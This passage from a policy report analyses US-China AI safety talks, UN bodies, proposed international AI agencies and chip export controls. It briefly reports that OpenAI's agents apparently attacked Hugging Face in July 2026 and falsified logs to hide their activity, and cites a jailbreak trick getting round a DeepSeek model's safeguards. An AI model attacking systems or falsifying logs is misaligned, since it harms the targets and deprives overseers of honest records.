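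The delay between an intrusion and a warning has several parts, and a different remedy shortens each one. The table uses invented figures for a warning that arrives 84 days after the intrusion.

| Part of the delay | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has not noticed the intrusion | 35 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| The company has not told its own government | 35 days | A legal deadline for reports |
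| Officials have not decided whether it meets the threshold | 10 days | A clear threshold, agreed in advance |
| The government has not told its counterpart | 3 days | A named contact who is always on duty |
| The counterpart has not warned whoever runs the system | 1 day | A prepared list of whom to call |

In this example, an instant hotline would save three days, and a law requiring companies to report within 72 hours of noticing an incident would save 32 days. Neither would shorten the first 35 days, before anyone notices the incident.

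The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that this first delay is a real problem. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing could have known about the attack for days before anyone in Washington could explain it.

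### Accident or attack?

Even a prompt warning may not convince the government that receives it that an incident was accidental. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Xiao, from the Chinese side, similarly fears that governments short of time and trust could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate.

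A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little, though its timing can make it more believable. Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it was an accident. They ask Washington, which says it was. If an innocent government would say so in perhaps 95 per cent of cases and a guilty one in 80 per cent, the answer raises the estimate to only 34 per cent.

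A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much stronger evidence of innocence, because an attacker rarely wants to reveal a successful break-in. If innocent governments gave such a warning in half of all cases and guilty ones in 5 per cent, it would raise the estimated probability of innocence from 30 to 81 per cent. If attackers learned to imitate this and sent early warnings in 30 per cent of cases, the estimate would rise only to 42 per cent.

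The sender could make imitation harder by providing things a real attacker would want to withhold, such as the agent's activity logs or help removing it from the network. The channel's rules would have to specify in advance how much to share, since officials in a crisis may be reluctant to give a rival anything.

### Who speaks for each government

Asia Society argues that the talks face a bureaucratic problem, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap", as well as a lack of trust. In both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models have little power, and the officials with power can't evaluate the models themselves.

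The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. Its position in Washington is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order.

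The June order sets up classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they can refuse. The tests might help officials judge how serious an incident is, though the classified results would be hard to share with China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is responsible for the dialogue because it grew out of his trade negotiations, although the Treasury has had little to do with AI policy. Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a role. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads for China, according to UDN. Beijing divides AI policy among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, and has not clearly given any of them the authority to evaluate frontier risks.

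The trade negotiators in charge of the dialogue, Bessent and He, both have access to their presidents, an advantage the Geneva talks lacked. But putting them in charge does not settle who would answer an urgent message about a misbehaving AI agent at night.

Asia Society thinks cooperation could begin with the risks of nuclear, radiological and biological weapons, because neither country wants others to acquire them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the United States already has experts in part of this field. Cyber risks are more urgent but harder to discuss because the United States has accused China of hacking. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce several limited arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty.

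### Different aims and the pull of trade

The two governments want different things from the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also insists that American companies must stay ahead, calling their lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

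Chinese officials see the dialogue as part of a wider plan for global rules. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says the United Nations should have a central role and that China is willing to keep talking to the United States. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. This disagreement would be serious in treaty negotiations, but it need not stop the two countries from warning each other about accidents.

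Trade could interfere more directly, because the dialogue operates inside the trade mechanism and either government can postpone an AI meeting to show displeasure over something else. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met anyway, which is encouraging, though cancelling a summit between presidents is a much bigger step than postponing a meeting of officials.

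Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The request is reasonable if the aim is to give experts a calm setting, but American officials might see it as a concession required for talks, especially since the United States imposes most of these restrictions. In any case, an emergency channel should not depend on the timing of trade measures, because it will be needed most when relations are bad.

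### Chinese proposals

Xiao also criticises her own government, which she says has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has therefore let the United States shape much of it. She suggests dividing the talks into three areas:

- On misuse by criminals and terrorists, the governments could name critical infrastructure that AI cyber operations must leave alone and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable activities.
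- On malfunctions, a joint technical group could meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices.
- On effects across society, they could cooperate on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change.

She expects the first to offer the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and the third to be the least politically sensitive. Starting with the third would produce goodwill but do little about the cross-border dangers that make the dialogue necessary.

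Xiao uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that cooperation can work in both directions. In her account, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agent. Anyone could download that model, so the episode shows that Chinese technology was useful, but not that the two governments worked together.

The state-run press is harsher about American policy. The China Daily editorial *中美人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supports the dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Bessent would probably answer that a country can limit what it sells to a rival and still warn it about accidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

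### American doubts

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most the relationship can support. He says the United States is ahead in AI, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more favourable argument from former American officials, who say the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would presumably learn about the United States in return. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the subject, since discussing rules for reporting incidents reveals far less than discussing how to test a model's hacking ability.

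Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, Trump's support could weaken if Chinese companies caught up.

### Track II dialogues

Experts can continue Track II dialogues, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, when governments won't talk. Officials join the experts in Track 1.5 meetings. Camp and Bachman want more scientists and engineers in both, partly because diplomats may not recognise a technical problem or know how to solve it.

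According to Xiao, experts in a growing number of Track II dialogues have already discussed many of the technical questions that the governments now face, including AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. One example is the Beijing meeting that produced the five red lines. She concludes that the main obstacles to official progress are political. Experts can draft a definition of a serious incident, but they can't require a ministry to respond when the other government calls.

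These meetings have probably helped most by giving each side a better idea of how the other thinks. Xiao and Asia Society, for example, both describe an "expertise-authority gap", though Xiao means the gap between governments and outside experts, while Asia Society mainly means the gap between agencies. Official decisions are harder to trace to Track II meetings. On 3 September, Xiao called for better communication about AI incidents, and the governments announced their channel three weeks later, but Bessent may have reached the idea independently after the summer's attacks.

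Even unofficial contact has become more difficult. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to meet, and that they worry attending could harm their employers or make travel harder. She proposes online platforms and meetings in third countries. A host country cannot assure researchers that they won't suffer at home for attending, so they would also need that assurance from their own governments.

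## Summits, the United Nations and proposed international agencies

A warning channel between the United States and China leaves out about 190 other governments, though a runaway AI agent or an engineered virus could reach any of them. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI at four summits, set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting at the United Nations, and drafted one binding treaty. China has also founded its own organisation. None of these bodies can inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model.

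### The summits

The AI summits have no charter or permanent members. Each host government chooses the guests and the subject, then drafts a legally non-binding statement that the guests can endorse or ignore.

| Summit | Endorsed the main statement | United States | China | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | A shared warning about catastrophic harm; an international scientific report |
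| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Company safety commitments; a promise to work on common risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | A voluntary statement, mainly on spreading AI's benefits |

The early meetings were mostly about the dangers of frontier models. In Seoul, ministers promised to work together to define thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The United Kingdom also refused to sign, because it thought the text had too little on national security and on how global governance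 would work.

Both leading powers endorsed the New Delhi statement, but it committed them to little. At the same summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The longer list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that governments have moved closer to common rules. The summits have achieved more by starting other projects, including the International AI Safety Report and several safety institutes. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

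### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Governments that ratify the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

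The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. China took no part in the negotiations. Signatories are not bound by the convention until they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

Even with many more members, the convention would do little about a race between states. It leaves out national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Members would meet to discuss how well the convention was working, but they would have no inspectors.

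### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits both to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise existing research without prescribing policy. No more than two can have the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel estimated in its first report that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. Most of the panel's seats therefore go to experts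 from countries with little of this computing power. This may help those countries trust the panel's findings, but it gives the panel no power over the companies it studies.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution founding its scientific panel on AI without a vote. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

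The panel's first report warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's scientific work. This is sensible for a new body that one of the two leading powers opposes, but it means that governments that accept the warning must look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

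Tanner and colleagues describe a private discussion in July 2026 in which participants saw growing agreement about AI risks, partly because the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report raise many of the same issues. Bengio leads both efforts, so the agreement between the two reports supports each one less than it would if different people had led them.

### The Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary, but the governments adopt no decisions. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

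Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments are more worried about missing out on AI than about a frontier model escaping control, so it will be hard to get them to join a safety agreement that offers nothing else.

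The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a somewhat larger task than the first. The UN General Assembly asked the session's co-chairs to negotiate "common understandings on priority areas" with governments beforehand. A review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, will draw on these understandings, and the General Assembly may use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's current members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after New York.

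### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council has far more legal power than the General Assembly, because it can impose obligations on every UN member. But the United States and China are among its five members with a veto.

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the Council. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common tests of misuse and loss of control (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). He also wanted better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents two months earlier, also supported incident reporting but thought the larger danger was that a few companies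 and countries would control powerful AI.

The ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to support because it adds little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make such weapons, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists to acquire them. A new agreement would add more if it also required developers to test their models and fix any that would help someone make these weapons, but this would again raise the question of how much help a model can give before it needs fixing.

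Council members disagreed about what to do. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that France wanted an international framework and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and urged governments to develop their own expertise and share best practices at international meetings.

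### Why the United States rejects global rules

President Trump's main objection is economic. The day before the briefing, he told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, The Times of Israel reported in *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He also said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there.

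Trump repeated the point at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying his administration would not allow any form of global regulation to control or stifle AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully (Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Yet when he met Xi the same day, he called for the two countries to cooperate on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He is evidently willing to talk to China about AI but objects to rules that others could use to restrain American companies.

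Lauren Lovelace of the US mission explained the American vote against the scientific panel by saying that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members without enough transparency and had exceeded its mandate.

Authoritarian influence is a reasonable worry for an agency with power to license models or inspect companies. China and its partners could try to win its elections, place their own people on its staff or use its inspections to spy. The same worry is a much weaker reason to oppose the panel, because countries cede no authority to it and it can't even recommend policies.

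The Trump administration takes part in international groups that it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026 the partnership had 24 signatories, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Chinese officials say the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, but they have also set up an organisation outside it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more joined within weeks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development"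 of an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. In August, WAICO had still not settled its leadership. Its priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The founding agreement promises safe AI in general terms. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that members must test their models or admit inspectors.

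The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU country. In the discussion Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants dismissed WAICO as an exercise in optics with no clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but SESEC's list includes ten African countries among the founders and 13 among the current members.

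Western critics suspect that China is using WAICO to spread its technology and standards. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese data centres may adopt Chinese technical rules without voting for them. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO's members will have a real say.

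As long as the United States blocks global AI rules, China can call for them without having to follow them, which is a reason to be cautious about its support. Accepting a rule that restricts its own developers and lets foreigners check compliance would be stronger evidence. Nobody has seriously offered China such a rule, so it has not had to decide.

But the help would have some value even if there were an ulterior motive. Governments told the UN that capacity-building was their first priority, and WAICO offers some. If Western countries want poorer countries to support safety standards, they will probably have to offer comparable help.

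### Five jobs for an international agency

Proposals for a "global AI agency" can describe very different bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by function into four types. The first would assess the science, the second would set standards and might monitor whether countries follow them, the third would develop AI or give more countries access to it, and the fourth would carry out safety research. The table treats inspection separately, because it requires much more trust than writing standards, and uses existing organisations to show how each type might work.

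| Function | Existing model | Who decides | Who pays | Who would hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Experts write; governments approve the summary | Voluntary contributions | Developers |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | An elected council of 36 countries | Members' dues | Developers |
| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency | An elected and appointed board of 35 countries | Mostly members' dues | Developers, with tests on protected computers |
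| Research safety together | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | One vote per member | Dues based on national income | The laboratory, or companies that lend it models |
| Build AI together | Intelsat, an early satellite organisation | Votes in proportion to investment | Member investors | The project |

The agencies lower in the table have more power. A biased scientific report can mislead governments, but they can read other reports. If a few officials took control of the only organisation allowed to build advanced AI, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist them with.

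### Assessing, setting standards and inspecting

The UN's AI panel already does the first job, but differently from the climate panel. Government delegates approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the conclusions hard to disown, but a full assessment takes years. The AI panel's experts report every year without such approval, though governments can ignore them more easily. AI is changing so fast that a report that took years would often be out of date before it appeared.

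A standards body for AI could copy the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. No single country can block a standard, but a country that won't comply must tell the others how its own rules differ. Such opt-outs are tolerable only if other countries can protect themselves. In aviation, they can refuse landing rights to an unsafe airline, but the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would not easily keep out a model whose weights are on the internet.

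In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect superintelligence projects. The IAEA's board usually decides by majority vote, so it can find a country in breach even if a powerful ally of that country objects. The board then reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

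The United States and China would probably refuse to let a majority of other countries make decisions about their most valuable industry. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids that problem by giving both a veto, but this also lets either block an inspection. A compromise would let inspections go ahead automatically under rules agreed beforehand and reserve the vetoes for decisions about sanctions. Either power could still block sanctions against itself, but inspectors would be able to detect a violation and at least warn the other power in time to respond.

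### A CERN for AI safety

A joint laboratory would let researchers from many countries share computers that few of their universities could afford. CERN, founded in 1954, does the same with equipment for physics research. Each member state has one vote, though wealthier members pay far more than others.

A safety laboratory of this kind could do useful work on an ordinary scientific budget. CERN spends very roughly $1.5 billion a year. At the earlier price of $30,000 a chip, that would buy 50,000 H100s if none of it went to buildings, electricity or staff. Running at half their peak speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 46 days. The laboratory could therefore study large models, but it would not keep up for long with companies that buy far more chips.

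An international AI laboratory modelled on CERN would struggle to follow CERN's rules on openness. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results, which is safe because research on the Higgs boson can't be used as a weapon. An AI laboratory would have to keep dangerous model weights and some findings secret, and a member state that wanted to cheat could send researchers to obtain them.

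Ho and colleagues raise two further difficulties. The best safety research needs access to the newest models, which companies may not want to share. Hiring many safety researchers could also leave fewer at the companies that build those models, where they might prevent more harm.

### One developer for the world

The most ambitious plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI. Member countries would ban all other such development and share the benefits of MAGIC's work, while companies could still build narrower systems.

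If MAGIC worked, it would end the race. The consortium would have no competitors, so it could take as long as it needed on safety. Every country would have to join or at least obey the ban, so the plan depends on the same inspection and enforcement as a treaty that halts development. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility and the rules for enforcing the ban to others.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, look for a project that a leading power might join. They think CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because most uses of AI will be commercial. Intelsat was a commercial project to build a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries, giving up some control in return for partners, money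 and customers.

Votes in Intelsat depended on investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, at first held about 61 per cent of the votes, which was enough to block any decision. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, so the United States could not make them alone. An agreement in the 1970s capped any member's votes at 40 per cent. An AI project could also start with one member holding the most control, which would then shrink on a schedule that all the members agreed at the beginning.

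Intelsat is a much more encouraging precedent for cooperation among allies than between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of it and set up its own satellite organisation in 1971. Two satellite systems could operate side by side without much danger, but two multinational AI projects would still be racing each other, and China would probably see an American-led project as a larger opponent.

Unlike a satellite, an AI model can be copied, so a single thief could take it. Members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among themselves. If five members each held one part and any three parts were enough to decrypt the weights, no government could run a stolen copy alone, and the project could continue if two members refused to take part. But three members could secretly combine their parts against the other two. Requiring all five parts would prevent that, though any member could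 then shut the project down.

Even if members divided the keys to the model's weights, the host country's soldiers could seize a working system, because computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. The project could spread its computers across several countries or install switches that let other members turn them off. Even then, the members' leaders would jointly hold extraordinary power, and their agreement with each other would not protect anyone else. Citizens would need courts, legislatures and perhaps non-members to monitor how the project used its models.

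### What middle powers can do without the two leaders

Many governments do not want to wait for the United States and China. In January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition that would start without the two leaders in AI, the United States and China. Its members would ban superintelligence projects at home, then restrict trade with countries that continued them. The pressure would grow as more countries joined, until both leaders preferred to join too.

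The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany draw their strongest leverage from the chip supply chain. It depends on Dutch machines, South Korean memory, and Japanese and German materials and parts that are hard to replace. If these countries stopped exports together, production of frontier AI chips would eventually stall.

Using that leverage would be dangerous for them. The Dutch government already keeps the most advanced lithography machines from China, so a new embargo would mainly hurt the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American companies. The United States could retaliate against countries that rely on its military protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts. The embargo would also take effect slowly, like any cut in chip supplies.

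The Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Countries worried about losing that access are in a poor position to threaten America's supply of chips.

Countries other than the United States and China could pool their money to build a frontier model. By the UN panel's figures, only about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside those two countries, and American companies own some of it. A joint model could make its members less dependent on the two countries and would give them first-hand knowledge to use in negotiations. It would also add a competitor, which increases the danger in most of the theoretical models of AI races unless the project is unusually careful.

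States could more realistically start with common rules for their own markets. The EU can require safety tests from any company that sells there, and the United Kingdom has more experience testing frontier models than most governments. Companies may prefer to meet one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market, though they can withhold a product, as some American companies have done in Europe. Market rules don't cover models that developers use only internally or that armies build for themselves.

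British ministers plan to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block a statement. China is not in the G7, but the group's leaders still agreed on little about frontier AI when they met AI executives in France in June 2026. They promised to protect children from harmful AI products, but their final texts did not mention the G7's own reporting system for advanced AI developers.

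Middle powers also differ in what they want. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the safety institutes' network. Holding both memberships is good bargaining for a country without a large AI industry, since both leading AI powers may offer it chips, training or investment. Such a country is harder to recruit into a coalition that would ask it to give up the offers from both.

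## Keeping a lead, chip controls and deterrence as alternatives to agreement

Many American officials and AI executives would rather stay ahead of China than depend on its promises for safety, though most of them accept some talks with Beijing. Others would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

### The case for staying ahead

A secret breach of an agreement could do more harm than a breach of export controls. If China secretly broke an agreement to limit training while the United States kept it, the United States might not find out until China had the more powerful model. If a smuggler gets some chips past export controls, China's total rises a little. Controls also don't require China's consent, which appeals to people who doubt that inspectors could catch a government determined to cheat.

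Talks can also shrink the leader's advantage before anyone signs an agreement. Suppose China is six months behind, and American companies work at half speed during a year of negotiations as a gesture of good faith. They make six months' worth of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, so the lead is gone even if the talks fail.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for a lead. It argues that the United States could get 12 to 24 months ahead by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It adds that a closer race would make companies and governments less cautious.

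A lead can help defenders. For example, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

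Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This result covers only one trick and a model from 2025, but the difference is large.

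Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead in AI, because the United States would then have more influence over China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

Dario Amodei wants both a slower frontier and strict chip controls. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that supporting controls did not conflict with his worry about a race. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, connects the two positions by arguing that if the United States is to slow down, it needs China to slow down too, and that chip controls can slow China without its agreement.

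Scott Bessent values the US lead as a defence against Chinese models, which he says attackers already use (AsiaOne). IFP wants a longer lead to gain time and leverage, but it also proposes preparations with China, so people can favour a lead without opposing agreement.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights, so this is also roughly the gap between open and closed models. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* put the gap at around six months late in the year.

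A six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks 55 per cent as long as the leader's. If the length doubled every four months, the figure would be 35 per cent.

These estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out models that companies keep for their own use. Anthropic says Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private. An average across many tests can also hide a larger gap in one skill, such as hacking. The estimates also don't measure which country's army or factories use AI better, and China could be ahead there even if its models are behind.

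If American companies stopped, China might take more or less time than the current gap to catch up. Chinese companies might catch up faster by distilling American models, or more slowly if they depend on American discoveries to show them what works.

Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, asks in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) how a slightly better model than a rival's would bring military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

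### How chip controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Sellers need a licence, which the department can refuse. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan needs a licence to ship them to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how the department widened the rules a year later to cover slightly weaker chips and shipments through other countries.

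Chinese companies got round the rules mainly by smuggling Nvidia chips and by renting chips in foreign data centres, which the rules had not covered because the chips never entered China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites IFP estimates that smuggled chips provided 22 per cent of China's AI computing power and rented chips another 24 per cent.

The rule of 16 November 2026 covers rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company from China, Russia, Iran or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

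The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 31 days, so a Chinese company could still train a fairly large model without anyone needing a licence. The company could not avoid the limit by splitting the work between data centres, because the rule counts them together.

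The rule makes several other changes:

- Data centres that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- If a data centre starts doing so later, it needs permission even for chips it already has.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments every month.
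- The Commerce Department formally withdraws the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. That rule would have controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips.

The effects appeared within days. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent expected its next model to take longer and that Alibaba might build fewer data centres. Moonshot AI dropped a $150 million deal to rent space in Indonesia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Announcements made in the first few weeks are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, especially because some large Chinese companies have stockpiled chips.

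Congress may go further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* lists four bills that senior House Republicans want to include in the annual defence law. One of them, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027.

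China had imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, and its mineral controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military. Beijing can therefore resume the wider ban quickly.

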